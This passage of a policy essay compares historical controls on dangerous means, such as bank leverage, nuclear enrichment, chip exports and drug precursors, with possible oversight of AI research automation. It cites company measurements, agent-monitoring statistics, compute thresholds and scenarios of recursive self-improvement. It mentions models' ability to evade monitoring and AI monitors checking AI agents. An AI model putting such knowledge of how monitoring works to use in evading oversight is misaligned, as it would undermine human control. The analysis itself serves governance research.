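How much the shift to non-banks undoes the control depends on the relative size of the two sectors. If banks hold assets of 500 and non-banks hold 100, bank assets fall by 10 and non-bank assets rise by 5, which offsets half the reduction. If banks hold only 250, their assets fall by 5, and the rise in non-bank assets offsets the whole reduction. Borrowing can also move abroad. When other countries tightened their rules, banks in the home country grew.

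Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, showed how much leverage could build up outside the banks. In early 1998 it had about $125 billion in assets on less than $5 billion of capital, a ratio of more than 25 to 1 before counting its derivatives. It had no leverage limit because it was a private fund for wealthy investors and institutions. Russia defaulted on its debt that August, and the fund's bets lost money at the same time. The fund lost more than 90 percent of its capital, according to GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). The Fed feared that a rapid sale of the fund's positions would harm already unsettled markets, so it arranged for private firms to put in new money.

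Long-Term Capital Management's main lenders were banks and securities firms that regulators supervised, but each lender saw mostly its own dealings with the fund. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) identified excessive leverage as the principal policy issue but did not recommend a cap. According to the Congressional Research Service (1999), the group relied mainly on lenders to restrain their borrowers, while conceding that lenders sometimes fail to do so. American Banker's *Clinton Panel* reported that the group also warned that direct regulation could drive hedge funds offshore. The fund's main investment vehicle was already a Cayman Islands partnership.

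Archegos Capital Management, which collapsed in March 2021, got around the oldest of these limits, the Federal Reserve's 50 percent margin rule. The rule would have applied if Archegos had borrowed to buy shares in the usual way. Instead it used *total return swaps*, contracts in which a bank buys the shares and passes on the gains and losses. Credit Suisse accepted margins averaging about 7.5 percent on these swaps, which allows leverage of about 13 to 1. Archegos was also exempt from most rules for investment advisers because it managed the fortune of one man, Bill Hwang.

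At its peak, Archegos had positions of around $160 billion in a small number of companies, and none of its banks knew how much it had borrowed from the others. When some of those companies' shares fell, Archegos could not pay its banks, and they rushed to sell the shares. The banks lost over $10 billion, more than half of it at Credit Suisse.

The British crisis of September 2022 involved pension funds, which most people consider cautious investors. Many had borrowed to buy long-term British government bonds, known as gilts, because gilts rise and fall in value along with the pensions the funds owe. Gilts are about as safe from default as any asset, but a rise of one percentage point in interest rates can cut the price of a long-dated gilt by about 20 percent. A fund with £100 of gilts and £25 of capital would then have only £5 of capital, and it would have to sell £60 of gilts to restore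 its original 4 to 1 ratio of gilts to capital.

Long-term rates rose by more than that within days of the government announcing large unfunded tax cuts. The funds sold gilts to meet demands for collateral, which pushed prices down further, until the Bank of England bought £19 billion of gilts. A risk-weighted rule that gives government bonds a weight of zero would not have revealed the danger, and nor would a leverage limit designed for banks, since 4 to 1 is low for a bank. Regulators have since required these funds to keep enough in reserve to survive a large rise in rates. Most of the funds were based in Ireland and Luxembourg, so Britain needed both countries' regulators to act as well.

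In all three cases, regulated banks had supplied much of the leverage. A supervisor with no authority over a hedge fund can still make the fund's banks demand more collateral from it. This works less well if the fund borrows from several banks and nobody adds up its total borrowing. In 1999, GAO was already criticizing regulators' limited ability to spot such risks.

### What supervisors can see

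Bank leverage is easier to control than most of these alternatives because banks already keep accounts that outside auditors check. A regulator can calculate the leverage ratio without predicting what a bank will do next or judging its motives.

The books are imperfect evidence, however, because Basel rules allow banks to calculate the ratio at the end of each quarter, so a bank benefits from looking smaller on that day. In 2008, before the ratio existed, the investment bank Lehman Brothers moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter to make its leverage look lower. The Basel Committee now tells supervisors to watch for such transactions and to require more capital if necessary.

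Accounting rules can also keep a loss out of a bank's leverage ratio even when everyone reports honestly. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank reported a leverage ratio of about 8 percent, twice the basic American minimum. It also had around $15 billion of losses, nearly as much as its entire capital, on bonds that it was allowed to value at their original cost. It failed the following March, when depositors withdrew their money.

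Bank supervisors don't rely on published accounts alone. The largest American banks have teams of government examiners permanently assigned to them, and some people now want to copy this arrangement for AI companies. Examiners can read internal risk reports, question staff and order changes in private. Banks accept this partly because a license gives them access to insured deposits and central bank loans, which a hedge fund doesn't have. Examiners can still be slow to act on what they find. At Silicon Valley Bank, they had identified weaknesses in the bank's risk management well before the run.

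Leverage limits also come in degrees, unlike a ban on a machine or an experiment. A large American banking group that dips into its leverage buffer can stay open, but it faces stricter limits on dividends and bonuses as its ratio falls. Regulators can likewise raise the minimum a little at a time, observe the effects, and reverse the last step if lending falls too far. In a related analysis of more than 1,600 estimates, Malovaná and colleagues found that changes to capital requirements reduced annual credit growth by about 0.7 percentage points, although banks with more capital tended to lend slightly more.

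## Conditions under which these controls have worked

Leverage limits slow borrowing at banks but have not ended banking crises. Whether they have worked depends on what people expected of them. A control on means can *prevent* an actor from ever acquiring a technology, *delay* its acquisition, make it more *costly*, or help others *detect* it in time to respond. If the technology is an amplifier, a control can also succeed by reducing the eventual harm.

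A regime can achieve one of these and fail at another. IAEA inspectors detected North Korea's violations, for example, but nobody prevented its first nuclear test. Delay and cost have visible effects, such as the tripled price of methamphetamine in 1995 or the gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's. Prevention is much harder to prove, because it depends on what someone would have done without the control.

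### The nuclear powers that never appeared

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of this problem. In a televised debate in October 1960, John F. Kennedy predicted that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). Five had tested a weapon by then. In March 1963, as president, he said he could imagine 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and many experts credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with keeping the number low, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

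The 1963 warning drew on a secret study by the defense secretary, Robert McNamara. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reproduces part of it. The study covered 19 countries and estimated how soon most of them could test a weapon and how much they wanted one. Sorting the countries by what happened later gives a rough test of the rival explanations.

| Outcome and 1963 rating | Countries | Number |
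|---|---|---|
| Built weapons | France, China, India, Israel | 4 |
| Did not; motivation "low" or "very low" | Canada, Japan, Italy, Belgium, Netherlands, Switzerland, Norway, Australia, Brazil | 9 |
| Did not; "USSR prohibits" | East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Poland | 3 |
| Did not; motivation higher or unclear | West Germany, Sweden, Egypt | 3 |

Nine of the fifteen countries that never built a bomb apparently had little interest in one, including Canada, which could have tested a weapon within two years. Three more had an ally that forbade them to build one. The remaining three were Sweden, West Germany and Egypt. McNamara thought Sweden could test a weapon within three years and West Germany within five, so technology was not the main obstacle for them either. Only Egypt wanted a bomb and was a long way from being able to make one. It asked the Soviet Union and China for weapons, and both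 refused.

Supply controls may still have mattered. The ratings were American guesses, and a country's motivation could change, as when Brazil later ran a secret nuclear program. The NPT may also have kept demand low by reassuring countries about their neighbors. The table leaves out Pakistan, North Korea, Iraq and Libya, which later tried hard to get the technology and so were the countries that supply controls could most affect. According to a 1966 intelligence estimate, Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa would each need "substantial outside help". South Africa built six weapons largely alone, and Pakistan got help through theft and smuggling.

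By 1985 American analysts attributed the slow spread of nuclear weapons mainly to weaker incentives, though they also credited the nonproliferation regime. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that the forecasts were too high. He says the word "proliferation", which in biology describes cells multiplying by division, led experts to treat the spread of weapons as automatic. He adds that they overlooked countries that unexpectedly gave up, while remembering those that unexpectedly built a bomb. If he is right, the gap between the forecasts and the number of countries that built weapons is a poor measure of what any policy achieved.

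Low demand and alliances therefore seem to explain most cases where a country never tried. Supply controls mattered for the few determined countries, mostly by delaying them. Brookings' *Predicting Proliferation* fits this reading, since it finds that outside assistance was a major factor in the spread that did occur.

### Detecting violations without revealing secrets

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) presents the most developed theory of when states can agree to limit a dual-use technology. The theory starts from the conflict between giving each side enough information to detect cheating and keeping inspectors from learning other military or commercial secrets.

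Two features of a technology determine how severe this conflict is. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the two uses require different development work, where the owner deploys it, and how fast the owner could convert it from one use to the other. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector who visits a uranium plant learns little about a country's tanks or its car industry, but one who visits a drone factory may learn about many other products.

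| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with a mix of checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones: no agreements |

Five technologies, including missiles and satellites, changed position over time, and these changes are especially useful as evidence. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two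 sides agreed on limits.

Satellites became harder to regulate. The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections because each side could identify the other's early satellites. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and armies and businesses came to depend on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

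Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies in 29 periods. By their own coding, 23 periods strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The sample includes failed negotiations as well as treaties, which is a strength. But Vaynman and Volpe judged both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and superpower relations also changed around 1970.

The theory also has to be extended to cover enabling technologies. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately left out components such as microprocessors and "the means of production", and expected most of what they excluded to be both hard to distinguish and widely used. They were also explaining agreements between rivals, whereas a government can license its own banks without fearing that its inspectors are spies, and can refuse to sell a machine abroad without the buyer's consent.

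### What governments want in return

Harris compares nuclear, biological and information technology and concludes that governments accept limits on themselves only if the stakes are high, which so far has meant a risk to human life. If they disagree about the threat, they also expect a reward. Countries without nuclear or biological technology insisted on access to it in exchange for giving up the weapons. Nobody could make a similar offer for cyber weapons, because the underlying technology was already widely available. Such a bargain therefore depends on suppliers having something that others cannot easily get.

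Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, examine five security agreements and reach similar conclusions, but put more weight on verification. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand entry at short notice, and a member cannot refuse. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union belonged to it while running a secret weapons program with more than 50,000 staff. The program came to light only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

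However, inspection does not guarantee a response. Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect Syria after Syria used chemical weapons. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot expel Russia because they decide everything by consensus.

### When a proxy stops tracking the danger

Inspectors and licensing officers also need something to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends training compute as a proxy for the danger of AI models because it correlates with the risk, it is a number, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. The same criteria would suit any proxy, and enrichment levels do well on all four. The phrase "reasonably anticipated", which decided whether gain-of-function projects went to review, gave officials no number to measure.

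*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term *misspecification* for rules whose proxies no longer serve their purpose. Such a rule may catch harmless conduct, miss dangerous conduct, or do both.

In 1991, American export controls on supercomputers covered any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Foreign companies were soon selling ordinary computers that fast, so the government raised the limit in six steps, reaching 85,000 million in 2000. On average, the limit doubled roughly every year. Engineers had also learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a buyer could get around any limit with enough small machines. The government kept using theoretical operations per second as its measure until 2006.

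In that case, the technology advanced beyond what the rule covered. In other cases, someone designs around the rule's wording. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path and came down before completing a circuit. It did not agree to a ban covering such missiles until 1979.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule regularly and updating it quickly. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* adds that regulators should have ways to notice when a measure is losing accuracy, so they can replace it before it fails. Both are sensible, but frequent changes make it harder for honest companies to plan. It is better to start with a proxy that measures something the harm physically requires. A uranium bomb will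 always need highly enriched uranium, whereas running a calculation on a single powerful machine was only one way to do it.

### Seven conditions

The history of the regimes and these theories together suggest seven conditions that favor a control on means.

1. Few suppliers can provide the technology. Only ASML sells EUV lithography machines, while countless companies handle chemicals that drug producers can use.
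2. Outsiders can see the activity. Banks keep audited accounts, but nobody sees a person printing a gun at home.
3. The dangerous level is separate from ordinary use. Nerve agents have almost no peaceful uses. A precision milling machine can make hip implants or centrifuge parts.
4. A measurable quantity tracks the danger. Enrichment has one, and gain-of-function research does not.
5. Substitutes are poor. Nothing replaces fissile material in a nuclear weapon, but methamphetamine producers kept finding new sources of decongestants.
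6. Suppliers and their governments want the control to succeed. Large DNA manufacturers are asking Congress for mandatory screening, whereas gun-kit companies designed their products to escape the law.
7. Those who forgo the technology get something in return. The NPT promises its members help with nuclear energy. American chip controls offer China nothing.

The list omits high stakes, the first of Harris's lessons, because they better explain why governments adopt a control than whether it works.

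The table below applies the conditions to the main regimes. The entries are judgments, and "partly" covers a wide range.

| Regime | Few suppliers | Visible | Separate level | Measurable | Poor substitutes | Willing suppliers | Reward | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Delay and detection |
| Machine tools (CoCom) | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Uncertain delay |
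| Chipmaking machines | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Delay of several years |
| AI chips | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Higher cost |
| Chemical weapons precursors | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Higher cost, some detection |
| Drug precursors | No | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Shortage lasting months |
| Synthetic DNA | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Too early to judge |
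| Gain-of-function research | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Unclear |
| Technical knowledge | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Short delays |
| Gun kits and files | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Perhaps fewer kits |
| Bank leverage | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Less borrowing at banks |

Some entries were hard to decide. Enrichment gets "partly" for a separate level because the same centrifuges make reactor fuel and bomb material, although the two products are easy to tell apart. Officials can read an AI chip's performance from a data sheet, but the danger depends on how many chips a buyer has in total. Drug precursors would probably have scored "yes" for few suppliers just before the 1995 shutdown. Non-bank lending is an imperfect substitute for bank lending, partly because many non-banks borrow from banks. The chemical weapons treaty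 rewards membership mainly by restricting trade with non-members.

### Which conditions are necessary

Controls can work even when there are many suppliers. The chemical weapons lists and bank leverage limits have had lasting effects in industries with thousands of companies, though in both cases the companies are identifiable and have a business to lose. Controls can also work when no technical level separates dangerous uses from harmless ones. The same lithography machine can make chips for phones or for weapons research, and the Dutch government withholds it from China. Without that separation, a control is more burdensome because it blocks harmless uses too.

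The lithography case also shows that a control can work, at least for some years, without rewarding the country it restricts. The Netherlands can refuse a sale without China's consent, but inspectors need a country's permission to enter, so a regime that depends on inspection usually has to offer something in return. A country that gets nothing has more reason to develop its own supply.

The other four conditions are at least partly present in all four regimes with lasting results, which cover enrichment, chipmaking machines, chemical weapons precursors and bank leverage. The case is strongest for visibility and poor substitutes, because a rule that nobody can check restrains only people who would have obeyed anyway, and a control on something easily replaced leads people to do the same thing another way. Measurable proxies and willing suppliers may be less essential. American antitrust law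 bans restraint of trade without using a proxy, though courts mostly apply it after the conduct has occurred. The Drug Enforcement Administration did not need willing suppliers in 1995 because it could shut them down. But a government can do that only to companies within its reach, so controls that cross borders need the cooperation of other governments.

These findings rest on a weak sample. Eight of the eleven regimes meet the visibility condition at least partly, so even if visibility had no bearing on success, there would be a 21 percent chance that all four lasting successes met it. With seven conditions to test, one could easily pass by luck. The regimes were also scored after their outcomes were known, so the scoring may be biased toward finding the conditions in the successful ones.

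The choice of cases also adds bias. Governments may never have tried to control technologies that looked impossible to control, and any such cases are missing here. The five agreements that Wasil and colleagues studied all came into effect, so they offer little evidence about why others never form. The United States also took part in all eleven regimes, and some of the successes may be due more to American power than to any feature of the technology.

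Changes within a single regime are better evidence than the table, because much else stays the same. American gun law relied on controlling the frame for decades, until cheap tools and plastics let people finish one at home. The methamphetamine shortage ended as producers found new supplies, even though the law had not weakened. Both controls became less effective when substitutes improved, which supports treating poor substitutes as a necessary condition.

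## How AI research automation compares with the precedents

AI research automation is harder to judge against these conditions than uranium or synthetic DNA, partly because people disagree about how much of it is happening. The leading companies published several measurements in 2026, but the measurements cover different things and some seem to conflict.

### What the companies have measured

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, chat messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. One Claude model examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate one rated how automated it was on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude at least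 collaborated on over 90 percent of the work.

Claude's share of the work rose steeply, from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent, but that share doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. For a fivefold speed-up, the human part would have to shrink to a fifth of the work, even if machines did the rest instantly. The raters were also Claude models, so any tendency to overrate Claude's contribution would inflate the 26 percent figure.

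Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The same gain in staff productivity could mean very different rates of overall progress, because how to convert one into the other is disputed. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its progress through staff productivity would take a gain about ten times the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that the equivalent of staff working five times as fast would be enough.

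Google DeepMind's figures point to less acceleration. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October, the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88 percent of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Yet on November 29 the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. Both statements can be true, because he was talking about AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones, and such help might only keep progress steady as further gains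 get harder. He was also explaining a quick run of product launches, which a company can speed up without making its models improve any faster.

Tests on particular tasks give uneven results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference (running finished models). Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which recent models had to discover a training technique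 as good as one in a human-written paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

Outsiders have little to check any of this against. Toner and colleagues described the public evidence as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Independent measures of finished models don't show whether automation contributed to progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, but traced it to reasoning models, which human researchers alone could have developed.

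### The conditions applied

The entries below are judgments, like those for the older regimes.

| Condition | Does AI research automation meet it? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes at the frontier, no a few months behind it | AI chips |
| Visible activity | Partly | Hedge fund borrowing |
| Separate dangerous level | No | Machine tools |
| Measurable quantity | Partly | Supercomputers |
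| Poor substitutes | Partly, and less each year | Supercomputers |
| Willing suppliers | Partly | Synthetic DNA |
| Reward for restraint | No | Chip controls |

Cost keeps the number of frontier developers small. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) calculates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The leading companies also depend on a very concentrated chip industry. But a larger number of developers are a few months behind the leaders, and some publish their models' weights, so a rule on three or four companies would delay progress by months rather than years unless it also covered those developers.

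Satellite images can show a large data center, but not whether the AI agents running in it are doing experiments or answering customers' questions. Inside the company, this activity is unusually easy to record because agents work through software that keeps logs. In August, Anthropic's monitoring system examined over a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, but only the 50 or so most urgent reach a human reviewer. Anthropic therefore relies on AI to monitor its agents, and a regulator reading the logs would probably have to do the same.

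The supervisors of the banks that lent to Long-Term Capital Management had a similar problem. The fund's records existed, but nobody outside it saw all of them. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. That would make the company visible to outsiders in the way a large bank is visible to its examiners. But the arrangement would be voluntary and limited to one company, whereas bank examiners have legal authority.

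No technical threshold separates dangerous research tools from ordinary ones. An engineer at an AI company and one at an online shop can use the same coding agent. Such agents are also widely used, and Anthropic counted about 235,000 people in a sample of sessions with its agent, Claude Code. Vaynman and Volpe group together technologies that are widely used and whose uses are hard to tell apart, and they find that states have reached no agreements on this group. A regulator could instead define the regulated activity by where it happens and at what scale, such as thousands of agents working on a frontier company's unreleased models. That would exempt the online shop, but a company could evade the rule by dividing the work or calling it product development.

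Suppliers' attitudes are mixed. Anthropic has called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to The Decoder, and OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed common limits. Like the DNA manufacturers, both companies would lose less by restraining themselves if their competitors had to do the same. But DNA manufacturers screen other people's orders, and an AI company would have to restrict its own use, with no separate seller to notice anything suspicious.

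Nobody currently offers a reward for holding back. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal, "Chips for Peace", to share the benefits of AI among countries that regulate their frontier developers and restrict supplies to countries that don't. The proposal copies the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, like that bargain, would work only while the members have something that outsiders cannot make.

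### Thresholds that have to fall

Regulators have mostly used training compute, the number of operations it takes to train a model, as their proxy for danger. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below that threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said a rule based only on 10²⁶ would miss some strong models, and that an incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face had escaped regulation for this reason. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

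Officials had to keep raising the old supercomputer limits because harmless machines became faster, whereas an AI training threshold has to fall because strong models come to need less computing to train. If training efficiency triples every year, then about two years after a tenfold cut, the threshold is as outdated as it was before the cut. Each cut also covers more developers, most of them harmless, so regulators lose the advantage of having few companies to watch. A training threshold also misses research automation itself, which uses computing to run models rather than train them. A company could train nothing new for months while thousands of copies of an existing model searched for better algorithms.

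Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems, because it measures a result instead of an input. But a lower loss, which means better text prediction, does not reliably mean a more capable model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, includes these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
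|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by more than 15 points, because o1 had much more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss does not measure. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3. Kaplan adds that a company could alter its loss figure by changing how it trains or tests a model. He also says that a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve. Anthropic would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

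### What would play the part of breakout time

An inspector could make a calculation for AI training that looks much like the one for centrifuges:

*training time = operations needed / (chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used)*

An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second, and a large training run might use 40 percent of that capacity. At that rate, the Huawei site at Horinger, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, would need about 36 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations. A site just under the November export rule's limit, with about 760 H100s, would need more than ten years.

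The number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability is much less certain than the SWU needed for a bomb. Making 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,360 SWU for any producer with the same tails assay. Better centrifuges finish that work sooner without reducing it, but better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. If they cut it to a third, the Horinger site could train an equally capable model in 12 days without new chips, and inspectors who counted its cooling units would see no change.

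The calculation also needs an endpoint. For a bomb, physics roughly determines how much fissile material is enough. Nobody knows how capable a model has to be before it can run AI research alone, or before that becomes dangerous. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning one on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature. Inspectors can add SWU together, but ten points on a capability index may be a small step at one level and a large one at another. Companies do not even share a scale for loss. Each measures it on its own data and in its own units (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves.

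The best available substitute may be METR's measure, the length of task that AI can reliably complete, since hours mean the same thing to everyone. According to The Next Web, this length has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Suppose a government worried about systems that could do a month's work (160 hours) unaided, and the best system could do a day's (8 hours). The gap is a factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings, which would take about 17 months at the faster rate and 30 at the slower. This estimate is useful as a rough warning, but the choice of a month is arbitrary and METR's tasks have clearer goals than most research.

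Extrapolating Anthropic's 26 percent is even less reliable. A straight line from 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August reaches 100 percent in early 2028. An S-curve, the usual pattern when people adopt a new technology, fits the same two points but puts the share above 90 percent by February 2027.

### A capacity that improves itself

AI systems that do AI research can help build systems that are better at it, and no precedent has a close equivalent. Centrifuges can't design better centrifuges, and although Iran's engineers learned from running theirs, this took years and the gains were limited. The closest mathematical match is a spiral of forced sales in finance, where each round of sales causes the next. The rounds usually get smaller, though, and a central bank can stop them by buying.

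Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on how much each round of improvements accelerates research and how much more work the next round needs. Suppose each round makes research 50 percent faster and the first takes 100 days. If every round needs 20 percent more work than the last, it takes 1.2 / 1.5, or 80 percent, as long. Ten rounds then take about 15 months and make research 58 times as fast. If every round needs twice as much work as the last, it takes a third longer, and ten rounds take almost 14 years. Nobody has measured the growth in required work precisely enough to tell which case is closer to reality, and Toner and colleagues warn that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

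Limited computing power may slow the process. Some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs, so a company with better ideas but no additional chips could not fully benefit from them. Davidson (2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*) agrees that this counts against an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, but thinks the effect is small given how companies probably measure their progress. He wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, only computing power still limits the pace, which would make chips a more important point of control than they are today.

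Self-improvement also makes delays in review matter more. The board that reviews dangerous virus research has 90 days to make a recommendation, and the virus changes little in that time. If AI research is running at five times its ordinary speed, it makes about 15 months of ordinary progress in 90 days.

| Speed of research | Ordinary progress during a 90-day review |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 months |
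| Twice as fast | 6 months |
| Five times as fast | 15 months |
| Five times at the start, ten times at the end | About 21 months |

No company has reported a fivefold speed-up, and Anthropic's own estimate in August was below the second row. A reviewer can also order the company to stop work until the decision, but its rivals can continue. The problem is worse for slower procedures. The Nuclear Suppliers Group spent more than seven years negotiating one rule on enrichment exports, but centrifuges changed so little in that time that the rule still made sense.

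### Whether anyone could verify it

Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in *Regulating AI Development* that the nuclear comparison fails on the most important point, detection. In his account, nuclear weapons are fairly easy to detect because they need mines, plants and tests. Biological weapons are harder to detect, though DNA suppliers can flag an order and large trials leave traces. AI development is the hardest because the knowledge is public, a data center for weather forecasting differs little from one for training AI, and anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds. He concludes that a government can hold companies on its own territory to account but cannot limit AI development worldwide.

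Koonin is right about weights and published knowledge, but he overstates the case on hardware. His example of undetectable training is a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster, a small training run by current standards. Frontier developers spend billions of dollars a quarter at sites that Epoch AI can measure from satellite images. Many of the proposals in Hatz's review treat advanced chips as the equivalent of fissile material, because both come through a narrow supply chain that governments can monitor.

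How long that remains true depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. By the formula above, a run of 10²⁶ operations completed in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, and one of 10²⁵ takes about 2,900. A site with 29,000 H100s is hard to hide, but many ordinary companies could house 2,900. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One of them, Plan A, would have made new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that McCandlish had written about most Claude models, so the strongest may have used more compute. Another commenter thought a pause would still be possible but could not last as long. That seems the fairest reading, since better algorithms shorten the time for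 which compute verification can work.

Koonin has two further objections that do not depend on detection. First, countries keep agreements when doing so requires little sacrifice, and AI offers military advantages that make cheating attractive. Second, restraint requires a greater sacrifice than it did with nuclear weapons, because it means giving up better medicine and faster science as well as a weapon. He expects democracies to comply visibly while authoritarian states comply only if they choose. This is a strong argument against a treaty without inspection, but a weaker one against domestic rules or chip controls, which do not need a rival's consent. The second objection also applies less to research automation than to AI in general. A limit on how fast AI systems improve their successors would leave doctors with the models they already have, though it would delay better ones.

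Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and defends the comparison on different grounds. She accepts the usual objections: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead it, experts disagree about the risks, and it changes quickly. But she argues that writers mostly use the analogy for purposes that do not require close similarity. They take from it concepts such as deterrence, warnings from failed policies, and examples of radical ideas that governments once took seriously. In one of the works, Toby Ord uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would leave rival AI teams close behind. Boudreaux and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded, where the Baruch Plan had failed, only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Hatz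 selected works meant to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so it is unsurprising that their writers found it useful, but a failed policy can still be instructive when the technologies differ.

Toner's alternative to nonproliferation is to use any delay in the spread of strong AI models to prepare for it. This is harder if AI speeds up research. If other developers stay six months behind the leader, society has six months to adapt to six months of progress at the ordinary pace. If the leader's research runs five times as fast, society must adapt to what would ordinarily be two and a half years of progress in the same six months.

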